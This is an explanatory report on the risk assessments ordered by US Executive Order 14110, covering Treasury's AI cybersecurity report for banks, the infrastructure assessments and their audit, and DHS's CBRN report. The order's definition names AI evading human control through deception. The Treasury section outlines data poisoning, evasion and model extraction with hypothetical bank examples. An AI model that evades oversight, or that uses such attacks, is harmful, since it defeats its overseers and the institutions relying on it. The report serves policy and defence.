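# The risk reports ordered by US Executive Order 14110 and what became of them after its revocation

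## What Executive Order 14110 told agencies to assess

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks for the first year alone, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), and several of these were reports on particular risks. The three most relevant here are the Treasury Department's report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, the Department of Homeland Security's on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and the Commerce Department's on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. All three departments had delivered their reports before President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

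The full text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long. It states eight principles, then gives instructions in eight sections, one for each principle: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. The security assessments are all in section 4, the first of the eight.

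### An instruction to officials

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, mostly to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Lawyers nonetheless accept them as part of the office, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*, an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. An order has legal force only where it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. Orders generally govern officials and agencies and affect private people only indirectly, according to a separate Congressional Research Service briefing, also titled *Executive Orders*.

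The definition of "agency" in Biden's order excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Biden encouraged them to contribute to the assessments but did not require them to.

These limits largely explain why the 2023 order leaned on reports. A president needs a statute to impose a general licensing or testing regime on AI companies, and Congress had not passed one. Six months after the signing, Axios' *AI executive order hits 6-month mark* (2024) described the order as driving US AI regulation while Congress moved much more slowly. But a president can have a department study a matter simply by telling it to. Presidents have done this since George Washington, whose request that the heads of departments submit "a clear account" of their affairs was, according to Richards, one of the first executive orders.

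To get what he wanted from private parties, Biden relied on powers granted by Congress. He used the Defense Production Act, which lets the President give priority to defence contracts and allocate materials for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from the developers of the most powerful models. He used emergency economic powers to have Commerce propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require grantees, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow a government framework for synthesis screening, which checks both the order and the customer.

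Section 13 limited agencies to existing law and available budgets, and gave outsiders no right to sue if a department missed a deadline. Pressure to deliver had to come from the White House, where section 12 set up an AI Council under the deputy chief of staff for policy to coordinate the work. A successor could remove that pressure at any time because, as Richards notes, a later president can generally revoke an earlier order.

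### The dual-use foundation model

Much of the safety section depends on one defined term, the "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks; "dual-use" is an older word from export control for goods with both civilian and military uses. Section 3(k) combines a description of how a developer builds the model with a test of what the model can do. The developer trains it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from raw data without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level, or could do so after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition gives three examples of such danger:

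- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards intended to block the dangerous uses. The drafters were therefore classifying models by what they could do without safeguards, which is important for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

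Capability is hard to test in a model that nobody has trained yet, so the drafters based company reporting on computing power instead. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, developers had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences), and owners had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The biological threshold does not fit the definition neatly, because a model trained mainly on gene or protein sequences has not obviously learned from "broad data", but the drafters seem to have wanted to cover such models anyway.

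The assessments did not cover the three dangers equally. Biden ordered two studies that bear directly on the first. The work on finance and infrastructure addresses the cyber danger, mostly from the defender's side. None of the ordered assessments mentions the third. The closest provision is a reporting rule that required developers to hand over the results of any red-team tests (structured attempts to make a system misbehave) on "self-replication or propagation".

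### The six assessments

The deadlines in the order are in days from 30 October 2023. Converted into dates, they fall as follows.

| Assessment and section | Author | Deadline | Addressee | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI in each critical-infrastructure sector, 4.3(a)(i) | Sector agencies and infrastructure regulators | 90 days: 28 January 2024, then at least yearly | Secretary of Homeland Security | Reported complete 29 January 2024 |
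| Best practices on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in finance, 4.3(a)(ii) | Treasury | 150 days: 28 March 2024 | The public | 27 March 2024 |
| Misuse of AI for CBRN threats, 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | 180 days: 27 April 2024 | The President | Announced 29 April 2024 |
| AI and biosecurity, 4.4(a)(ii) | National Academies, under contract to the Defense Department | Contract within 120 days: 27 February 2024; no date for the study | Secretary of Defense and four other officials | Contract reported 28 March 2024; study still at an early stage in June 2024 |
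| Synthetic content, 4.5(a) | Commerce | 240 days: 26 June 2024 | Budget director and national security adviser | Reported submitted 26 July 2024 |
| Open-weight dual-use foundation models, 4.6 | Commerce, through NTIA | 270 days: 26 July 2024 | The President | Reported ready 26 July 2024, then published |

A "sector agency" is the federal agency responsible for risk in one infrastructure sector, such as Treasury for finance. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the part of Commerce that advises on communications policy. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private body that advises the government on scientific questions.

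The White House announced each batch of tasks as complete and on schedule. The January and April announcements came on a Monday, probably because their deadlines had fallen on the weekend before. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024) reported that the 150-day tasks, including Treasury's report, were complete. On the day of the last deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the open-weight report as prepared and due for release "soon".

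Outside confirmation is less complete. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two other Stanford centres kept a line-by-line tracker of the order, and they counted a task as implemented only if there was public evidence separate from the White House's fact sheets. By the last status update, in June 2024, they had counted Treasury's report and Homeland Security's, the latter because the department had released selected findings. (The tracker dates that evidence to 27 March in one column and 29 April in another. The April date also fits the White House's announcement.) They had not counted the sector assessments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that nine agencies had sent theirs to Homeland Security, but the Stanford centres found public proof from only one, the Energy Department,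 which released a summary in April.

The synthetic-content report surveys ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated images, audio, video and text. A public draft came out in April 2024, and Commerce had sent the final version to the White House by October. Commerce had 180 days after submission to write guidance, and the White House budget office had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content. If both had used all their time, the work would have ended in mid-2025, after the order was revoked.

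### How the wording shaped the reports

In a single sentence, the order told Treasury to "issue a public report on best practices for financial institutions" to manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Because the report was public, Treasury had to leave out anything banks tell their supervisors in confidence and anything that would help an attacker. Treasury could meet the instruction by describing what careful firms already do, without estimating the size of the danger or proposing new rules. The instruction did not cover other common worries about AI in finance, such as unfair lending decisions or many trading firms relying on the same model. Treasury went slightly beyond it, since the White House summary that Stanford HAI quotes describes the finished report as also covering fraud. The report was meant for banks and insurers, which could follow the advice or ignore it.

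The sector agencies faced a wider question and wrote for a much smaller audience. They had to assess "potential risks related to the use of AI" in their sectors, including ways in which deploying it might expose systems to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and to consider remedies. This wording most directly covers operators' own use of AI, such as a utility that hands part of its grid control to a model. Only a generous reading would include an attacker who uses AI against a utility that has none. The assessments went to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the order did not call for publication. This made it easier for agencies to be candid about weak points in power stations or hospitals, but it also meant that outsiders could not check the work. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) reported that the nine agencies had together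 covered all sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors, but that does not show how well they covered them.

Of the six, only the sector assessments were to be repeated. They were yearly, and the second round was due on 28 January 2025, eight days after the revocation. They also had the clearest path to binding rules. Homeland Security had to write safety guidelines for infrastructure operators that incorporated the AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guidance on finding and managing AI risks. Within 240 days of those guidelines, the national security adviser and the budget director had to coordinate steps to make all or part of them mandatory. Homeland Security released the guidelines on 26 April 2024, so the deadline for coordinating those steps was 22 December, four weeks before Biden left office.

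The order told the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate "the potential for AI to be misused" to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, with a particular focus on biological weapons, and to consider how AI could help counter them. The word "misused" limits the evaluation to deliberate harm, so it excludes a laboratory accident caused by a model's bad advice. The department had to consult experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and third-party model evaluators. It had 180 days to report, and the report only had to describe "the progress of these efforts", which suggests the order called for only an interim account.

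On policy, though, Homeland Security had far more room than Treasury. It had to identify the types of AI model that may present CBRN risks and make recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of them, including requirements for safety evaluations. The clause covers "types of AI models" in general and does not use the term dual-use foundation model. Homeland Security could therefore consider specialised biological models, such as those for designing proteins or other molecules, which can be too small and narrow to meet the section 3(k) definition of that term.

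The report was addressed to the President, who can see classified material, so the department could in principle write frankly about which capabilities worried it. The clause did not require it to publish anything. On 29 April 2024 the department announced that the report was complete and released a fact sheet with selected findings. People outside government first learned of the findings from this selection, and Stanford HAI relied on it to mark the task as done.

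The order required NTIA to run "a public consultation process" on models with open weights, involving companies, academics, civil society and others, and then to write a report to the President "based on input from the process". The consultation had to cover the risk that people would fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or remove its safeguards, the benefits to innovation and safety research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both. The White House later reported hundreds of public comments. Anyone could read the submissions and see how NTIA had used them, and a report based on public comments is hard to keep secret. But a consultation gathers only what people choose to send, many of those with most to contribute, the developers and their critics, had a stake in the answer, and the clause did not tell NTIA to test any models.

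Section 4.6 is also more balanced than the CBRN clause. It opens by stating that widely available weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and it calls for a report on "potential benefits, risks, and implications". The CBRN clause directed Homeland Security to evaluate misuse and mentioned benefits only in a subordinate clause. Two departments following these two instructions could have assessed the same model and written reports with quite different tones, without either making a factual error.

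Section 4 gave the Energy Department 270 days to draw up and begin carrying out a plan for tools that could evaluate whether AI systems generate outputs that amount to nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had to run a pilot using AI to look for vulnerabilities in government software, then report the results to the national security adviser. Homeland Security could in principle draw on Energy's expertise for its CBRN report, but that report was due 90 days before Energy's plan.

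The order also required the Secretary of Defense to contract with the National Academies for a study, giving the Biden administration a second, outside assessment of biological risks. The study had to cover how AI can increase biosecurity risks, including through generative models trained on biological data; the national security implications of using government-held datasets, especially on pathogens, to train such models; how AI can reduce biosecurity risks; and any further concerns about AI and synthetic biology, the redesign of organisms at the genetic level. Homeland Security's instruction has no counterpart to the second topic, since it concerns models and barely covers the data used to train them. The order set a deadline for signing the contract but not for completing the study. The committee's first meeting was set for 14 June 2024, seven weeks after Homeland Security's deadline.

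## The finance and critical-infrastructure assessments of early 2024

Treasury's assessment was the first of the six that people outside government could read in full. The department released it on 27 March 2024, according to its press notice, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report* (2024). The sector agencies had sent their assessments to Homeland Security two months earlier, but those stayed confidential. Outsiders learned about them indirectly, from guidelines that Homeland Security issued in April and an audit for Congress in December.

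### Treasury's 42 interviews

The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) is based mainly on 42 interviews that officials held in late 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. An annex lists 42 external participants, so officials probably interviewed each one once.

Fifteen of the participants are banks or credit unions, ten of them large (such as JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Wells Fargo) and five small (such as Passumpsic Bank). Four more are other financial companies, including Mastercard. Six are industry associations and councils, and five are big technology suppliers such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The rest are two "core providers" (firms that run basic deposit, loan and payment software for banks), four security and anti-fraud firms, three consultancies, a research group and two government bodies.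 One of the government bodies, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is a bureau of Treasury, so it is not really external. The list includes no consumer organisation. Industry groups helped Treasury with the outreach, including committees of the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, which represents trade associations and the most critical financial firms.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn what firms already do, what worries their security staff and where they feel short of data or people, but they don't reliably show how often anything happens. Treasury mostly reported the answers as the views of "some", "many" or "most" participants, so a reader cannot tell whether "many" means eight firms or thirty. It acknowledged that it was recording participants' perceptions and did not offer an authoritative assessment of how much AI the sector uses.

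Even the perceptions are hard to compare, because participants disagreed on what "artificial intelligence" means. One firm preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that users still make the decisions. Two banks running the same fraud software could have given different answers when officials asked whether they used AI.

Many participants also had an interest in the answers, since vendors sell AI security products and banks want flexible rules. Every participant told the U.S. Treasury that current US financial regulation allows "prudent innovation". The industry council was more direct in its own paper, which Treasury printed as an annex. It argued that uncertainty about regulation can slow the adoption of new tools even where controls work, and that regulators should judge a firm's overall risk management. Treasury neither endorsed nor rejected these arguments. It expressly declined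 to say whether the rules had gaps, and it left consumer protection, discrimination and financial stability for later work.

The interviews give a plausible picture of how banks were using AI at the time. For more than a decade, many had used machine learning to detect fraud. For cybersecurity, they were adding tools that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, because older tools recognise only known malware. They were much more careful with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most firms avoided the public versions, ran the models in private cloud systems and started with low-risk uses such as help with writing code.

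### Criminals with AI tools

Treasury divided the threats into attacks in which criminals use AI and attacks on the AI systems that banks run.

The first kind can happen even if the bank uses no AI. Much of it is social engineering, which means tricking a person instead of breaking into a machine. For example, a criminal who wants a bank employee to redirect a payment can use a language model to write a fluent message in the style of a regular supplier, with details from social media. The model can do this for a thousand employees as easily as for one.

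The same tools can help with the technical side of an attack. Signature-based security software compares each file with a database of known malicious code, so a criminal who has a model rewrite an old program slightly may get it past the check. Attackers can also use AI tools built for defenders to find weak points in a bank's network faster. Banks need time to install security patches, so if attackers find and exploit flaws faster, more of them will get in before a bank has patched its systems. Treasury also warned that criminals could run a disinformation campaign alongside an attack, for instance by spreading rumours that a bank is failing while they disrupt its website.

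Impersonation was a chief concern of the financial institutions. Some banks verify customers by voice, video or typing rhythm, all of which AI can imitate. Treasury thought that even a live video call with a known client might no longer be enough to confirm identity. It cited press and industry reports of two cases. In 2019, fraudsters reportedly used a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice to get nearly $250,000 out of a British subsidiary. In early 2024, fraudsters posing as a company's chief financial officer on a video call reportedly led an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million.

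A slower fraud uses a synthetic identity, a fake person assembled from several real people's data. The criminal opens an account in that name, builds a credit record by behaving like an ordinary customer for months or years, then takes out large loans and vanishes. Generative AI could make such identities more convincing and cheaper to produce.

The U.S. Treasury backed this account with large figures for fraud, but none of them measures AI's share:

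- An analysis by the consultancy Auriemma Group put the cost of synthetic identity fraud to US lenders at $6 billion in 2016. Elsewhere in the report, Treasury gave a similar figure as a current annual cost.
- In a survey by Wakefield Research for Deduce, a company that sells protection against this fraud, 87% of lenders had extended credit to synthetic customers. The researchers could not link the growth they reported to AI.
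- About 42% of the 3.8 million suspicious-activity and other reports that firms filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in 2021 concerned identity. That was before the current generation of chatbots.

Treasury could therefore say that fraud was large and growing and that AI was well suited to it, but not how much of the growth came from AI. Some of its interviewees expected attackers to have the advantage at first, while many believed that most AI-related risks were no different from ordinary software weaknesses and that banks could manage them in the same way. Most financial institutions said the successful real-world attacks so far had mainly involved social engineering and identity spoofing.

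### Attacks on a bank's own models

An AI system is open to attacks that ordinary software mostly avoids, because its behaviour depends on the data that trained it. An attacker who cannot change the program may still be able to influence the data. The U.S. Treasury listed four kinds of attack, each illustrated below with a hypothetical bank example.

**Data poisoning** means corrupting the training data, or the model's weights directly, so that the model learns the wrong thing. For example, a bank might retrain its card-fraud model each month on recent payments, marking as legitimate any payment that no customer disputes. A gang could make hundreds of small payments between cards and shops that it controls and dispute none of them. The model would learn that this pattern is safe, and the gang could then repeat it with stolen cards.

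In data leakage during inference, an attacker extracts confidential information from a finished model by querying it. If a bank has trained an assistant on loan files, a persistent outsider might get it to reproduce parts of a customer's file, or might infer from its answers what the training data contained.

**Evasion** is the attempt to get a wrong answer by careful choice of input. A money launderer might vary the size and timing of transfers until the monitoring system stops flagging them. (Treasury described evasion as corrupting the model, but in the usual sense of the word the attacker leaves the model as it is and tailors the input.)

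In **model extraction**, an attacker sends a model many queries, records the answers and trains a copy that behaves in nearly the same way. A fraud ring could submit thousands of online credit applications, note which ones the bank approves, and build its own version of the scoring model. It could then test fraudulent applications on the copy, where the bank cannot see the failed attempts, before submitting them.

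These attacks are easier for insiders, who may have direct access to the data or the model. The evidence for these threats is weaker than for impersonation. Only a few of the institutions had begun to study attacks specific to AI, relying on references such as a technical publication from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Treasury reported no case of an attacker poisoning or stealing a bank's model, perhaps because such attacks were rare or because banks were not yet looking for them.

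### What small banks lack

The Treasury report's most distinctive findings concern two gaps between institutions, one in the capacity to build AI systems and one in the data needed to detect fraud.

One firm told officials it had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention. Small banks said they had neither the staff nor the computing resources to develop models and depended entirely on vendors. Some had trouble getting even their own data back from their core providers. Treasury thought moving to cloud services could narrow the gap, since banks can use AI tools more readily when their data is already in the cloud. Early movers would still have had longer to experiment.

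Money alone would not close the data gap, because fraud models are trained on past fraud and a bank with millions of customers has seen far more of it than a bank in one county. One large firm estimated that models trained only on its own records had cut its fraud by 50%. Even if a small bank hired the same engineers, it would have too few examples to train on.

Sharing data could solve this. Since 1999, financial firms have exchanged warnings about cyber threats through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but no equivalent clearinghouse existed for fraud. The American Bankers Association was designing a pilot exchange, and Treasury suggested that the government could contribute its own historical fraud reports to a common pool. Pooling also carries risks. Fraud records contain sensitive details about customers, and old records may over-represent some groups of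 people, in which case a model trained on them would be biased too. Firms with the most data also have less incentive to share it, because they have the least need for data from others.

The U.S. Treasury also expected fraudsters blocked at large banks to move on to small ones, so better defences at large banks could leave small ones worse off. It also reported that several interviewees thought small banks might lose out to bigger rivals, leaving a more concentrated industry. Both ideas are plausible, but Treasury gave no data for either. The evidence for the gap itself is somewhat better, because large firms, small firms and vendors described it in similar terms, but only five small institutions took part, out of thousands in the sector.

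### Advice to banks and Treasury's next steps

The order had asked for best practices, and Treasury collected them from the same interviews. The general advice is to treat AI as another source of risk and manage it through the risk-management systems a bank already has. The business unit that uses a model has primary responsibility for it, a central risk team oversees the unit, and auditors check both. A bank should give AI systems at least the same cybersecurity as its other systems and protect training data as carefully as live customer data.

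Other advice was more specific to AI. Treasury suggested that banks ask each vendor whether a product contains AI, whose model it uses, how long the vendor keeps the bank's data and whether it will give notice of changes. These questions are useful because a bank's supplier often has AI suppliers of its own, which the bank may never have heard of. To counter impersonation, Treasury recommended several independent identity checks and noted that NIST had advised years earlier against codes sent by text message. Hardware keys and passkeys are safer but cost more. Treasury also advised banks to avoid generative AI where they must be able to explain a decision.

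The practices are ones that careful firms reported following, and Treasury did not test whether they reduce losses.

The final chapter covers ten problems and what Treasury meant to do about most of them:

| Problem | What Treasury undertook |
|---|---|
| No common AI vocabulary | Develop one with regulators and industry; a first glossary is in the report |
| Gap in capacity to build AI | Bring core providers, regulators and consumer advocates together; explore ways to widen small firms' access |
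| Gap in fraud data | Improve the sharing of its own data; set up an internal anti-fraud team |
| Possible fragmentation of rules | Map existing and expected rules with regulators and industry; explore closer coordination |
| AI Risk Management Framework too general for finance | Help set up a working group towards a finance version |
| Unknown origin of training data | Consider with other agencies whether to pursue common practices and labels |
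| Models that cannot explain their outputs | Study the effects on cybersecurity and fraud work |
| Shortage of skilled staff | No specific undertaking; the report recommends training |
| Weak digital identity checks | Monitor and, where appropriate, support new standards |
| Differing approaches abroad | Continue work with other countries and international bodies |

The vocabulary project mattered because a bank, its vendor and its supervisor will read a rule about AI systems as covering different products if they define "AI" differently. Treasury also disliked the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because, in its view, the word implies an intention the software does not have and may lead people to trust the software too much.

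Many banks said they already followed the core of the AI Risk Management Framework but found it hard to turn into firm-wide controls for generative AI. In response, Treasury planned to work on a financial-sector profile of the framework through the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The profile would put the framework's general advice into terms that bank risk officers use.

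Explainability here means that a system can give consistent reasons for its output. Most of the firms called it a challenge, especially for generative AI. A bank that lets a model refuse a payment may have to tell the customer why, and a large language model cannot reliably provide the reason. The firms were therefore limiting such models to tasks where nobody would ask for an explanation. They wanted research into better methods, and Treasury saw a need for a testing and audit procedure suited to banks of different sizes.

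Some firms worried that state, federal and foreign authorities would each write different rules. The U.S. Treasury offered to map the rules and perhaps recommend coordinating groups. It could do little more, because several of the main bank regulators are independent of it. Throughout, Treasury promised only to "explore" or "monitor" issues or "work with" others, and it set no dates.

### The sector assessments and the April guidelines

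As the sector agency for finance, Treasury also had to send Homeland Security an assessment while preparing its own public report. The best public account of what Treasury and the other eight agencies delivered comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and obtained all the assessments. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), there were 17, one for each of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors and one for elections.

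The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that coordinates infrastructure protection, held a workshop for the agencies in early November 2023. According to GAO's main account, CISA gave them a template and a list of risk categories in December. If that date is right, the agencies had less than two months to fill in the template.

CISA used three categories of risk: "attacks using AI", attacks on AI systems, and failures in the way operators design or run those systems. By including the first, CISA read the order's instruction broadly, to cover attacks on operators that use no AI themselves.

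The public got its first view of the results in *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risk*, the safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Homeland Security dated them 26 April 2024 and announced them on the 29th. CISA led the work, its director Jen Easterly said in a statement that appears in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, and it drew on its own analysis of the 17 assessments. The document has 28 pages, according to SC Media's *Defending infrastructure, securing systems key to CISA's new AI guidelines*, and is organised around the same three categories:

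- **Attacks using AI**, in which someone uses AI to plan, automate or scale up a physical or cyber attack. GAO's example is deceptive messages that get staff to reveal sensitive information about a facility.
- **Attacks on AI systems** that support infrastructure. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists tampering with algorithms or data, evasion, interruption of service, and the extraction of models or the data behind them. These largely match Treasury's four kinds of attack on banks.
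- **Failures in design and implementation**, where nobody attacks. Hogan Lovells mentions poor maintenance, statistical bias, brittle systems that break in unfamiliar conditions, and operators who trust a system too much or too little.

The third category goes beyond Treasury's report, which dealt mainly with criminals. For example, a grid operator's forecasting model may fail in the first severe cold spell after installation simply because its training data contained no such weather.

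Homeland Security based its recommendations on the four functions of the AI Risk Management Framework. According to ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an operator should build an organisation that takes AI risk seriously ("govern"), understand where and how it uses AI ("map"), find repeatable ways to track the risks ("measure"), and act on the most important ones ("manage"). The guidelines also apply in part to AI vendors. The security news site Duo quotes a passage telling operators to find out where they depend on vendors and to agree who is responsible for which safeguards.

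All of this was voluntary, though the order had opened a route to making it mandatory. Many operators may also have been unable to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that AI systems would require expertise that many infrastructure providers did not have. Small banks had told Treasury something similar.

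The guidelines also reported some combined findings from the assessments. The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which Homeland Security sorted into ten groups, including forecasting, detection of unusual events, customer service and physical security. Their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions already partly automated and expected to use it for more complex tasks later. The agencies consistently saw AI as a way for adversaries to extend existing cyber tactics. The government did not publish the assessments. Because GAO considered their contents potentially sensitive, it did not say which sector any of its criticisms concerned.

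### What the auditors found missing

GAO began its audit in February 2024, soon after the agencies had delivered their assessments, and published it on 18 December. It judged the assessments against six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk, including NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment for information systems and the AI Risk Management Framework. It checked the list with experts, including Homeland Security officials, then rated each assessment as covering each activity fully, partially or not at all.

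| Activity | Assessments that covered it fully (of 17) | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete; one of them, for example, did not give its sources |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks: threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | Sixteen were partial and one did not address it; only one assessment covered likelihood |
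| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None combined likelihood with impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not address it |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | Seven did so in part and ten not at all |

The agencies had described well enough what AI was doing in their sectors and what could go wrong, but they had not worked out which problems mattered most. A water company, for example, might use one model to set chemical doses and another to answer billing questions. A dosing error could injure people, while a billing error would only annoy them. But the dosing model might have three independent safeguards behind it, and the billing model might fail every day. The company needs to know both the harm and the likelihood of each failure before it can decide where to spend money. Because the assessments neither rated the level of risk nor linked risks to remedies, Homeland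 Security had no sound basis for comparing sectors such as dams and hospitals.

The agencies said that 90 days was too short, that AI was changing quickly, and that there was little data on its uses or failures in their sectors. Most had also followed guidance and a template in which Homeland Security had not asked them to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match remedies to risks. GAO accepted this last point and directed its only recommendation at Homeland Security. Lack of consultation does not seem to have been the problem, since 17 of the 18 industry councils GAO questioned said the agencies had asked for their views.

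GAO's test shows whether an assessment contains the right parts, not whether its judgments are good, so an agency could have passed by inventing a probability. Agencies also lacked incident records, without which an estimate of likelihood is mostly opinion. The centre at Georgetown pointed out that the sectors had no clear idea of what counts as an AI incident, which incidents to report or where to report them. Still, an agency can rank risks roughly without exact frequencies, and CISA's revised template of August 2024 asked for rankings or percentages.

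Treasury's public report would have fallen short on much the same points. It documented its method, the uses of AI and a long list of threats and remedies, but it did not estimate how likely a poisoned fraud-detection model is compared with a cloned voice, which the order had not required. Both exercises therefore left the government with a list of AI's dangers to infrastructure that it could not properly rank.

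GAO found that the improved August template still did not fully address likelihood or the level of risk. Homeland Security's November 2024 framework on who is responsible for AI safety in infrastructure covered impact but not likelihood. GAO urged the department to fix its guidance in time for the second round of assessments, due in January 2025. Homeland Security agreed and estimated it would finish by 31 March, two months after the assessments were due. The recommendation was still open in July 2026, according to GAO.

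## The Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

While its cybersecurity agency collected the sector assessments, the Department of Homeland Security also assessed whether people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD), which Congress set up in 2018 as the department's centre of expertise on such weapons, did the work. CWMD finished a 24-page report in late April 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. This section relies on news coverage of the report from June, when it came out, and on what Mary Ellen Callahan, the head of CWMD, told Congress and interviewers about it.

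### An office facing closure

Callahan took over CWMD in August 2023, two months before Biden signed the order, and the office was under threat of termination for part of the following winter. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024) told a House subcommittee on 20 March that the uncertainty had contributed to the departure of 24 federal employees between October and February, about a tenth of the staff. Most of them probably left during the six months the office had to write the report.

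In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), Callahan presented the report as proof of the office's worth. The office does not seem to have exaggerated the threat, though wanting to prove its worth gave it a motive to. Callahan called the report "clear eyed and not alarmist" and said that working on it had left her less worried than before.

CWMD gathered its evidence mainly by asking people. Callahan said her staff spoke to every major developer of large language models, foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics, then circulated their findings among the other agencies several times. Like Treasury's interviews with banks, this produced informed opinion, some of it from companies with an interest in the answer. The order had also told the department to evaluate what AI models could do. One direct way to do this is to give two groups the same harmless stand-in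 task, let only one use the model, and compare the results. Neither Callahan nor the press mentioned any such trial by CWMD.

Despite the four threats in its title, the report is mainly about chemistry and biology. Callahan explained in an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official* that AI had advanced further in those fields and that much of their basic information was on the open internet, where developers could collect it for training, whereas nuclear research often sits on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was also writing a classified report on nuclear threats, so CWMD left that subject to the department.

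On 29 April the department released only selected findings. MeriTalk dates the release of the full text to 21 June. Bloomberg Government, whose reporters saw it first, gives 24 June in *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). No outlet reported an official reason for the gap of about eight weeks. Callahan told FedScoop in May that the President's advisers had recommended making the report public, and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* linked the June release to that apparent recommendation. Most likely, the White House decided on publication only after it had received the report, and the decision and any final checks took time.

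For those eight weeks, the public had little information beyond the fact sheet. ABC News headlined its story *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, in the present tense. Callahan's view was more cautious.

### From an idea to a weapon

CWMD argued that publicly available AI tools could lower the barrier for malicious people who want to learn how to make and deliver chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). In her March testimony, Callahan had said that AI models suggest new agents to legitimate researchers, help them design experiments and help them work out why an experiment failed. Help with failed experiments is probably the biggest change from a textbook or a search engine, which cannot respond to a particular person's failed attempt. Callahan expected the barrier to fall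 for people at every level of skill.

CWMD wrote this as a forecast. Some of the chemical and biological models of the time failed often, invented facts or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS*. CWMD expected them to become more accurate, although Axios added that some AI experts thought certain errors would be hard to remove. In May 2024, Callahan repeated a common comparison, that using ChatGPT was like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and that a graduate student might be next. On 1 July, she said on the podcast that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. In September, she told an audience at Georgia Tech that AI was still not advanced enough to help the average person build such weapons.

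Much of the information was already online, so a chatbot that only repeats it adds little danger, but one that selects and explains information and corrects mistakes could add a lot. Callahan made the second point when she told FedScoop that generative AI could turn scattered facts into a "mosaic". But nobody reported an estimate from CWMD of how much AI added to what people could already find online or in a library, so it is unclear how far AI would "lower the barrier".

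Knowledge alone is not enough to make a weapon, and access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, according to Nextgov. Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that physically making such weapons "remains hard". She saw the many steps between an idea and an attack as chances to stop an attacker, an approach she called "pathway defeat".

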